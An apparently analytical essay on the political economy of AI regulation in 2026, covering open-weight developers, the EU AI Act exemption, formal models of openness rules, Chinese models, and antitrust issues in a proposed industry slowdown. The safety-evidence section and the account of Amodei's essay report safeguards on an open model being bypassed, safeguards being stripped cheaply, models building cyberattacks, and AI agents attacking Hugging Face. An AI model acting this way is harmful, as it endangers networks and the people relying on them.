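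Free-riding could explain low spending on general causes such as pre-emption, but not low spending on decisions about a single company. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models, Anthropic had no one to free-ride on, yet it spent only about $2 million on lobbying that quarter. This is only one case, and an imperfect one, because the order came less than three weeks before the quarter ended. A better test would compare what companies spend on rules that affect the whole industry with what they spend on decisions that affect only themselves. Federal lobbying reports do not allow this comparison, because they list the subjects a company lobbied on but give only one spending total.

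## What open-weight developers and communities want from AI rules

When the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, Anthropic could comply by cutting off access to its own servers. A developer that has published a model's weights (its trained parameters) can't withdraw the model this way, because other people have copies on their own computers. The developer also can't monitor how people use those copies, correct flaws in them or stop anyone from removing their safeguards.

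A law can therefore rule out open release without mentioning it. Suppose developers must withdraw a model within a day of discovering that it has a dangerous ability, or pay a penalty of $1 billion. Two developers, one closed and one open, each expect to earn $50 million from a new model, and each has a 10% chance of discovering such an ability. If the closed developer discovers one, it will withdraw its model and lose at most $50 million, so its expected loss from the rule is at most $5 million. The open developer cannot comply after release. Its expected penalty is $100 million, twice what it expects to earn, so it will keep the weights private or abandon the model.

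California's SB 1047 raised this problem by requiring that developers be able to shut down their models. Legislators amended the requirement to cover only copies under the developer's control, but start-ups still worried about losing Meta's open models.

Disclosure duties are much easier for open developers to meet, because writing a safety framework or publishing test results costs about the same whether or not the weights are public. Open developers can also test models before release, but they cannot begin with a few trusted customers and widen access as they learn more, so one bad result may determine whether they release the weights at all.

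### Companies, nonprofit laboratories and volunteers

Companies that give away weights usually expect to earn money another way. Many sell a complement, a product that customers use together with the model. In the earlier example of an AI market, customers bought 100 units at $10 each, and each unit needed $4 of computing. If a free model lets anyone offer the same service for $5, and customers then buy 150 units, the computing supplier's sales rise from $400 to $600. The closed developer's profit falls from $600 to $150, even if it matches the new price and keeps every customer.

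Nvidia has an incentive to support open models because it could sell more chips if they spread the use of AI (Shepard, 2026). It also publishes its own open models, called Nemotron. Alibaba releases the weights of its Qwen models and charges businesses to run them on its cloud. A company that is behind its competitors may also want to release open models to lower the price of a rival's main product, or to get developers used to its own tools.

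These reasons can change. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that Meta made the weights of its Llama models widely available through 2025 but kept those of Muse Spark private in 2026. OpenAI moved partly in the other direction, adding open-weight models to its range while keeping its best ones closed. A company in this position wants the freedom to release weights and no liability for what others do with them. It also wants a definition of "open" loose enough to allow commercial restrictions.

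Nonprofit laboratories have less reason to want a loose definition of open-source AI. The Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, publishes training data and code as well as weights, and The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, calls it the open-source leader. A strict definition would require little change from such a laboratory and would deny the label to companies that publish only weights. But a laboratory that depends on grants has no product revenue to pay for audits or insurance. Publishing its training data also makes it easier for copyright holders to find their work in it and sue.

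Volunteers mostly adapt models that others have trained. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen alone, though companies made some of these. Volunteers need a steady supply of good models and some assurance that sharing a modified one will not bring legal trouble. Olson's collective action problem is worse for them than for companies, because each volunteer has little to lose from a bad rule, and they are scattered across many countries and often anonymous.

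They therefore depend on companies to speak for them. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). Most are companies, including Nvidia, Meta, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz, but Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI also signed.

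The letter's requests reflect this membership. Its signatories want more computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and laws that permit distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Volunteers would benefit from most of this, but the signatories do not ask for legal protection for individuals who share modified models. Volunteers' allies could also accept a compromise that is unworkable for volunteers, such as a registration requirement that a company could assign to one employee but that would make a hobbyist give up.

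### Mistral and the European exemption

Mistral's campaign over the EU's AI Act is the best-known case of an open-weight company influencing a law. Cédric O was France's minister for digital affairs until 2022 and then became an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder. In June 2023 he helped organise a letter in which more than 150 European executives warned that the European Parliament's draft would damage Europe's competitiveness. That September the French government appointed O and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, to a committee advising it on generative AI.

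In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties. Mensch argued publicly at the time that the law should regulate applications of AI, not the underlying models.

Mistral got only part of what it wanted. The final Act imposes binding duties on model developers, but it exempts developers of some open models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and supplying information to businesses that build on their models. Exempt developers outside the EU also need not appoint a representative there. All exempt developers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

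To qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. The exemption does not cover models that a developer charges for or models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also exclude models whose licences forbid commercial use or require the largest users to negotiate separate terms.

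The AI Act's exemption for open-weight models is worth little to a sizeable company. It probably saves less than the €360,000 per model that The Future Society estimated for documentation and quality management under a stricter draft. It matters more to a university or a small nonprofit. Most volunteers do not need it, because under the Commission's guidelines a person who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Mistral had a much larger stake in the Act's threshold for systemic risk, because any model above it faces stricter duties even if its weights are public.

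In February 2024, before the Act had received final approval, Mistral released its most capable model without the weights, sold it through Microsoft's cloud and announced a €15 million investment from Microsoft. Some members of the European Parliament complained that they had made concessions to Mistral as an independent European champion of open AI, and that it was now working with an American giant. Mistral went on releasing the weights of other models, and the deal does not show that its earlier arguments were insincere. But it suggests that supporting openness during a negotiation does little to commit a company to openness afterwards.

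Mistral's influence is also hard to isolate. O and Mensch had unusually good access to the French government, which then argued for much the same position as their company. But France had wanted a national AI champion for years, and Germany had its own, Aleph Alpha, to protect. Both governments might have opposed the Parliament's draft anyway.

### Where the law draws the line for "open"

An exemption for open models gives developers a reason to argue over the definition of "open". *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines the choice of definition. In the model, a developer has already built a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist firm adapts it for a particular use. The regulator sets a threshold on a scale of openness from 0 to 1. A developer that falls short of the threshold pays a penalty, which can represent the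 cost of the duties that open models are exempt from. The developer and the specialist bargain over how to divide the revenue. The developer then decides how open to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it.

Greater openness costs the developer revenue, because it can charge less for access, and it costs money to document and release the model safely. In return the developer gains some reputation and passes the expense of running the model on to others. Ignoring any change in the specialist's improvements, the developer prefers to meet the threshold rather than stay closed when

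**penalty ≥ threshold × (revenue share + cost of full release − reputation gain − hosting cost)**

where each term in brackets is its value at the end of the scale where it is largest.

For example, suppose the product brings in $100 million and the closed developer would keep 90% of it. Hosting a fully closed model costs $10 million, releasing a fully open one costs $100 million, and full openness brings reputation worth $10 million.

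| Developer's choice | Share of revenue ($m) | Reputation ($m) | Cost of release ($m) | Hosting ($m) | Profit before any penalty ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 80 |
| Openness of 0.3 | 63 | 3 | 30 | 7 | 29 |
| Openness of 0.6 | 36 | 6 | 60 | 4 | −22 |

If the threshold is 0.3 and the penalty is below $51 million, the developer keeps its model closed and pays the penalty. A larger penalty makes it open the model to exactly 0.3. If the threshold is 0.6, the developer would lose money by complying, so it keeps the model closed until the penalty reaches $80 million and then leaves the market.

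Qiu and colleagues find all of these outcomes in their full model. They also find that when the original model performs poorly, a well-chosen rule can leave both firms better off, because openness lets the specialist improve the product a lot. When the original model is already strong, a rule that increases openness mostly moves profit from the developer to the specialist.

Applied to Europe, the model suggests that an exemption worth a few hundred thousand euros will not persuade a leading closed developer to publish its weights. The exemption mainly rewards developers that would have published anyway, and it gives those that just miss the threshold a reason to lobby for a lower one. However, the model includes only one developer and one specialist, and it assumes that openness is generally good. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator would also have to consider the safety risks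 of more capable models.

### How incumbents adjust openness and price

Xu and colleagues add competition over time. An established developer chooses whether to charge a high or low fee and how open to make its model. A deployer, such as a company building a coding assistant, adapts the model and sells the result. In the second period a cheap competitor arrives, and the deployer decides whether to switch.

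Openness in this model includes documentation and tools as well as weights. It makes the incumbent's model easier to adapt, which increases use and revenue straight away. But the deployer can reuse much of what the incumbent has published when it adapts the competitor's model. Experience has the opposite effect, because a deployer that has used one model heavily knows how to get good results from it, and the baseline model assumes that none of this knowledge transfers. The deployer stays with the incumbent if

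**strength of learning × use in the first period ≥ incumbent's openness in the first period**

The table applies Xu and colleagues' formulas to the parameter values in one of their illustrations. The units are arbitrary, and the maximum openness is 1.5.

| Strength of learning | Incumbent's fee | Openness | Use in first period | Does the deployer stay? | Incumbent's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
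| 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.1 | No | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | Yes | 7.9 |
| 0.26 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | Yes | 9.5 |
| 0.26, with full openness required | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.1 | No | 7.8 |

When learning is weak, the incumbent cannot keep the deployer at a reasonable cost, so it opens its model fully and charges a high fee until the competitor arrives. When learning is somewhat stronger, it restricts openness to make switching harder. When learning is stronger still, it charges little and publishes a lot, because heavy early use ties the deployer to its model.

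A law requiring full openness makes this last strategy impossible. The incumbent can no longer keep the deployer, so it goes back to charging the high fee. Use in the first period falls from 5.4 to 3.1, even though the model is more open. Adapting the competitor's model becomes easier in the second period, but in the table's example that gain is too small to offset the loss, and total welfare falls by about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

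With these parameters, the trap appears only when the strength of learning is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the upper limit of the range analysed. At 0.25, the same requirement would raise welfare by about 6%. The trap can also disappear if some of the deployer's experience carries over to the competitor's model, as it probably would for many simple uses.

The last column of the table shows what each incumbent would pay to stop the requirement. An incumbent with learning at 0.10 would pay nothing because it already chooses full openness. At 0.20 it would pay about 0.1, and at 0.26 about 1.7. The strongest opponent of compulsory openness could therefore be a company that already publishes a lot. No current law requires anything close to full openness, and the model leaves out safety and differences in quality between the two developers' AI models.

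### Two accusations

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered action against Chinese developers, and people in the industry began to argue about motives.

Critics accuse closed developers of citing danger to get rid of cheap competitors. David Sacks has warned that greater scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Constantin reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) that the leading closed developers would gain most from a crackdown. Their stake is large because a free model of similar quality limits what they can charge.

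OpenAI's behaviour fits this account badly. It had not signed the July letter when Constantin wrote, but three days later both it and Google were listed as signatories. Signing a letter commits a company to very little, and both companies also release some open models. Anthropic, which did not sign, fits better. But Dario Amodei wrote in Anthropic's reply that it was not seeking a ban on open-weight models as a category. He proposed focusing on chip exports and rigorous testing before release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

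Amodei has argued for years that a developer cannot undo the release of a frontier model, as The Next Web notes, so his concern predates Kimi K3. His motive could still be commercial, because Anthropic has sold closed models for most of that time.

Open-weight companies face the opposite accusation, that they cite freedom to escape duties their competitors have to meet. Mistral's campaign lends this some support, as does the habit, which Qiu and colleagues describe, of marketing models as "open-source" while concealing important design decisions. The July letter calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", a standard that would suit companies wanting to release models without prior approval. It fits open weights poorly, because nobody can recall them once the harm has occurred. But many of the signatories only use open models, so they have no developer duties to escape, though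 they would lose a cheap supplier if restrictions passed.

### The safety evidence

The strongest recent evidence for caution concerns GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could build complete cyberattacks on its own, much as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could five months earlier. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards.

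Fasano and colleagues published these results through Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, so independent confirmation matters. The US government's testing centre separately judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far, which supports the claim about its abilities. Better safeguards might not have helped for long, since anyone with a few thousand dollars of computing power can remove them, according to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China. The report also cites public accounts of attacks on several large South Korean banks, in which the attacker used an open-source tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

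Supporters of open weights answer that defenders need capable models too, and that closed models can be stolen or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. The July letter contains no measurements to support this, but some evidence exists elsewhere. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems. They also report that organisations given early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Powerful models evidently help defenders. These organisations did not need published weights, but one that Anthropic left out of its programme might have.

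The balance could also differ between fields. A company can often fix a software flaw within days of finding it. Amodei worries that in biology a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while the defence would take years. If so, evidence that open models help protect computer networks is of little use in judging whether it is safe to release one with strong biological skills.

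Restricting American releases would also have less effect than it seems if comparable Chinese weights are available. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview gave defenders about five months before GLM-5.3 appeared. That time was valuable, but restricting American developers could not have extended it.

### American proposals on Chinese models

American companies already rely heavily on Chinese open models. Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service, and the company behind the coding tool Cursor built one of its models on a version of Kimi. In October 2026 the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The House report argues that Beijing is deliberately creating this dependence by supporting developers that lose money on low prices. It adds that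 some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate terms.

The administration has so far avoided a ban. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in July that it could sanction Chinese developers found to have stolen intellectual property by distilling American models. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the administration had not put any company on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over those allegations, though Zhipu was already on the list. In November officials were discussing a milder plan, which they hoped would discourage the use of Chinese models without restricting it. Companies would have to say on their websites which Chinese models they use.

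The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which advanced in Congress in September, would encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of models from foreign adversaries, according to Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), an editorial in a Chinese state newspaper. American open-weight developers such as Nvidia and Reflection AI would gain from both measures. Closed developers would gain from the warnings about foreign models but face stronger competition at home. Bessent also told Congress that more American open-source models were key to competing with China, according to Revell (2026) in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*.

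A warning can raise a foreign rival's costs, as a tariff does, by making its customers pay for extra checks or defend their choice in public. It may still be justified, because some security concerns are real. But it is hard to act on, because people can rename, modify and combine open models, and a company may not know that its product contains a Chinese one. Airbnb could manage a duty to trace a model's origin, but if that duty extended to everyone who shares a modified model, it would fall hardest on volunteers, who have played little part in the debate.

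### China's draft export controls

China may also limit the supply of open-weight models. On 16 October 2026 its government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported that month in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers and offers simplified licensing for new open-source exports.

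Simplified licensing would let companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek keep most of the commercial benefit of open release, and it fits the Chinese government's stated aim of building an open-source ecosystem with international influence. But officials would still decide whether a model could be released, and they would do so before publication, the last point at which anyone can control the weights. Developers would therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with those officials. Foreign start-ups and volunteers could keep models they had already downloaded but would have no say in whether new ones were released.

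## When competitors ask permission to slow down together

A delay hurts a developer less when its competitors have to wait too. A rule can impose a shared delay. Developers could also agree to one themselves, but American antitrust law treats agreements between competitors to limit production about as harshly as price-fixing. In autumn 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies talked publicly about slowing down together, and one of them asked the government for permission to discuss it.

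### From an essay to a lawsuit

The idea was already circulating by summer. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the legal researcher Felstead (2026) recounts that Anthropic's in-house institute wrote in June that it expected the company to slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July, Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill to exempt AI companies from antitrust law when they share information about threats, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. That exemption would be narrow, because warning a competitor about a danger doesn't limit what either company sells.

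On 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued for slowing down because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The essay proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to do immediately. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Finally, democracies would try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei called parts of the second step "legally challenging" and wanted the US government to "mediate or at least enable these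 discussions". The commentator Erick Erickson quoted this passage in his column *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026). Amodei wrote that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety.

The same day, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Two days later he said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. On 15 September its head of policy, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*).

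Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint built almost entirely from public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance, and they seek an injunction and triple damages. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation.

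The complaint also cites the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. That is weak evidence of bad intent, because a company trying to obey the law would also ask first. Altman's statement that OpenAI would go ahead anyway gives the plaintiffs a better argument, but they still have to show that the companies made an agreement and did not merely express similar opinions.

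The Trump administration was hostile to the request. David Sacks, who had been its AI adviser, told the companies to stop pretending they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators, and described the exemption they wanted as broad, whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow one. In business slang, a moat is anything that protects an established company from competitors.

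### One payoff table, two theories

Suppose two developers each choose whether to race or slow down. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, in billions of dollars a year:

| | B races | B slows |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **A slows** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

If B races, A earns 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. If B slows, A earns 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. So A earns more by racing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. They both race and each earn 2, although they would each earn 3 if they could bind themselves to slow down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

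The table doesn't show why slowing together is worth more. It might reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin both companies, or it might bring them ordinary cartel profit, because they spend less on new models and can charge more for the ones they have. The next table gives an example of each. In the safety example, one racing developer is enough to create the full risk.

| A's situation | Safety version: profit before catastrophe | Safety version: expected loss from catastrophe | Cartel version: profit | A's payoff in both versions |
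|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Both slow | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| A races alone | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| A slows alone | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A sincere developer and a cynical one would both race if left alone, and both would ask for permission to coordinate, so no one can tell from the request alone which theory is right.

The two versions have different effects on everyone else. Suppose that in the safety version, customers lose 1 because better products arrive later, but the public is spared 5 in expected harm. Adding the companies' joint gain of 2, society is better off by 6. In the cartel version, suppose customers lose 3 and nobody is any safer. Even with the companies' gain of 2, society is worse off by 1. A real agreement could easily combine the two, since a slowdown that made AI safer might also let the companies charge more.

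Either kind of agreement also needs a way to catch cheats. Suppose developers A and B each value a year's profit at 60% of the previous year's. If A secretly races, it earns one unit more each year than it would by complying, until B notices and starts racing too. After that, A earns one unit less each year than it would have by complying. If B notices after one year, A gains 1 and loses future profits worth 1.5 today, so it complies. If B takes two years to notice, A's gain is worth 1.6 today and its loss only 0.9, so it cheats. A price-fixing cartel also needs to catch cheats, so a developer's enthusiasm for verification is not by itself a sign of good faith.

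### How a safety pact would differ from a cartel

Outsiders can learn more from the terms of an agreement than from the fact that companies want one.

| Feature | If the aim is safety | If the aim is cartel profit |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Companies still compete to sell their existing models | The agreement also limits discounts or the supply of existing models |
| Other developers | Anyone who passes the safety test can go ahead | Newcomers have to wait however safe their models are |
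| End of the pause | It ends when developers meet a stated safety condition | It has no end, or the members decide |
| Verification | An independent body checks safety work and can report problems to the authorities | Members check one another's output |
| Openness | Governments and the public can see the talks and the terms | Members keep them private |

Rising prices would be ambiguous evidence, because even a sincere slowdown would mean fewer new models and so less pressure to cut prices. An agreement to restrict something that has no bearing on danger, such as discounts on a year-old model, would be more suspicious.

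Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett designed a scheme that would satisfy the condition about ending a pause. In Felstead's summary, evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models. The developers then investigate and reduce the danger, and resume work once the models meet safety thresholds set in advance. A cartel would have little use for such a scheme, because good test results would end the pause even if it was still profitable.

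### How the actual proposals compare

Amodei's three steps concern safety standards and the pace of development, not prices. Their effect on other developers is harder to judge. The essay says a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". We would expect this claim under either theory, and it would appeal most to the leading developer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it.

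Erickson argues that outside audits would burden start-ups more than Anthropic, but the cost estimates above suggest that audits alone would deter few serious competitors. A limit on the rate of progress could matter more. If it applied only to the most capable models, developers that are behind could catch up, which a cartel would have little reason to want. The leaders would keep their lead if the limit held everyone to the same rate of improvement.

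Erickson also objected that the September essay omitted product liability, which would cost Anthropic more than audits. Amodei addressed liability in the November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as arguing that AI regulation should not weaken existing liability, that complying with the regulation should not shield companies from lawsuits, and that states should mostly be free to go further than federal law. A company that wanted only protection would have had reason to ask for the opposite on all three points, although Anthropic gives up little by endorsing liability that already exists.

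The September plan is weakest on how the slowdown would end. Amodei writes that "pacing does not mean halting" and that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger if developers used it well. But the outline of the three steps does not set a trigger, a condition for speeding up again or a judge of whether developers have met it. In June, Anthropic's own institute had said that a credible pause has to specify all three. The November essay's principles for legislation include a speed limit meant to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, which at least ties the restriction to a particular danger.

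Amodei named METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, as a possible verifier and compared it to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sacks replied that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Karpf's objection, summarised in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), is instead that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by a company can report a broken promise but can't punish it. Amodei did call on governments to require other developers to accept evaluators, and the November principles would put that requirement into law. If the law included penalties, it would answer much of Karpf's objection.

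The record on openness is mixed. The proposal and the responses to it were public, and few cartels invite the government to their meetings. However, OpenAI disclosed its talks with competitors only after they had gone on for several weeks. Government involvement also doesn't guarantee good intentions, as Stigler's example of the airlines shows.

Together, the proposals look more like a safety agreement than a cartel, mainly because they include outside evaluators and keep liability in place. But they don't specify the terms that would matter most to competitors and customers, and the agreement could turn into a cartel if its members set those terms themselves.

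### Should the government grant a waiver?

Supporters of a waiver can argue that only a binding agreement will work. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, asked developers to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. One company pausing alone would mostly change which company was in the lead.

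Current law makes a binding agreement to pause very risky. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harm, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering any justification. Felstead thinks a pause could count as an agreement to limit output. Purely voluntary pauses raise little concern, and separate contracts between each developer and a shared auditor would be easier to defend than a formal pact. But the commitments, notifications, verification and penalties that make a pause effective would also prove in court that an agreement existed.

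A court might not accept safety as a defence even if it did weigh the benefits. An American engineers' association once banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead sees some merit in the argument that AI is different because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. A company's lawyers may still advise against spending years in court to test that argument.

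Opponents answer that competitors have often used safety as a cover for limiting competition. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) gave this as a reason not to make doing so easier. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. An exemption would also cover companies that already dominate their market, and Congress might struggle to repeal it.

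Companies can also do a lot without an antitrust waiver. Anthropic and OpenAI didn't need permission to invite evaluators in, and Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than people in the debate suggest. An American waiver also wouldn't protect the companies everywhere, and Constantin notes that they have nobody to ask for one in Europe.

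The Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found that most of its experts opposed an exemption, and that they most commonly thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan. One preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. Another would have accepted either an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination. The Chamber did not name the experts or say how many gave each answer, so its findings are better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each view is.

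Guidance is probably enough for sharing test methods or warnings about threats. It would give less protection to a binding pause, because a letter from the Justice Department does not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing. The subscribers sued six days after Amodei's essay appeared, without waiting for any federal agency to act.

Felstead's cleanest solution needs no waiver. If Congress required frontier developers to stop when their models crossed specified danger thresholds, each would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with its competitors. Legislators would also decide what would trigger a pause, when it would end and who would verify it, which the September plan left largely to the companies. Developers would have a strong incentive to lobby over the thresholds, but they would have to do so in an ordinary legislative fight that their customers and smaller rivals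 could join. Felstead saw no sign in June that such a law was imminent.

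## How to tell self-interest from public interest, and what weakens the incentive

The companies that proposed slowing down together could have wanted safety, cartel profit or both, and a similar doubt hangs over any rule that a company supports. Carpenter and Moss set out what an accuser would need to show to resolve it. Someone who claims that an industry has captured a policy should:

- give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong
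- show that the policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
- show that the industry meant to move it, and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change

"The law should help innovation" is too vague an account of the public interest, because people could defend or attack almost any rule in its name. A more specific goal, such as halving the expected harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks for less than $100 million a year, is still open to dispute, but people can check whether a rule meets it.

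Many accusations fail the last requirement. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president against seeking repeal of the law regulating railways. Olney predicted that the commission enforcing it would take "the business and railroad view of things". His letter shows only what one interested observer expected, though scholars have often quoted it as evidence that the railways captured the commission.

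In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission decided not to open more frequencies to broadcasting. Economists later attributed this to established stations that wanted to keep competitors off the air. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that historical research found essentially no evidence for this explanation, and that listeners and manufacturers had also supported the decision. Wallach writes in *What Is Regulatory Capture?* that broadcasters were split, and that some were the strongest supporters of expansion.

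Even bribery may not be enough to show that an industry has captured its regulator. Some officials at the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, took bribes and excessive gifts. But Christopher Carrigan found that the agency's emphasis on energy production had broad public support, so it might have made the same decisions without the bribes and gifts.

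Wallach objects that the standard is almost impossible to meet. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, Stigler's airline example, probably comes closest to meeting it, but they have doubts about the evidence even there. Wallach also warns that a charge of capture can replace argument about a policy's merits, because the accuser can dismiss the policy's defenders as tools of special interests.

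### Why profit does not prove motive

Stigler thought that researchers should deduce the intended effects of a law from its actual effects. The economist Roger Noll objected that every regulation moves income from some people to others, so researchers who look for winners will almost certainly find some.

A company's support for a rule it already follows is also ambiguous. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi noted that large firms had stopped asking for changes to American limits on cotton dust once they complied with them, and he presumed that the firms now valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss answer that inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing any American policy could also explain why the rule lasted. Anthropic's support for SB 53, which required much of what the company already did, could likewise reflect self-interest or public interest.

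Suppose half of all companies care only about profit and the other half also care about safety. If a safety rule is profitable, all of the first group and 80% of the second support it. Learning that a company supports the rule then raises the probability that it cares only about profit from 50% to 56%. If the rule would cost companies money, perhaps 10% of the first group support it for the publicity, along with the same 80% of the second. Learning that a company supports this rule lowers the probability from 50% to 11%. A company's position is therefore most informative when its profits and its stated principles conflict.

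A company's motive for supporting a rule also doesn't determine whether the rule is good. In the 2000s the tobacco company Philip Morris lobbied for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate tobacco, and Wallach finds it easy to believe that the company wanted protection from new competitors. Even if it did, the regulation could still have improved public health.

### The dispute between Sacks and Amodei

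On 14 October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulation, in reply to a post by its co-founder Jack Clark. Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

Dario Amodei replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He wrote that SB 53's revenue threshold protected start-ups and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of it. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic, because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

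The argument resumed in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts and Sacks repeated the charge. In a post on X, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" and help smaller competitors. Sacks replied that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. It would make models queue for approval and handicap the United States against China, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

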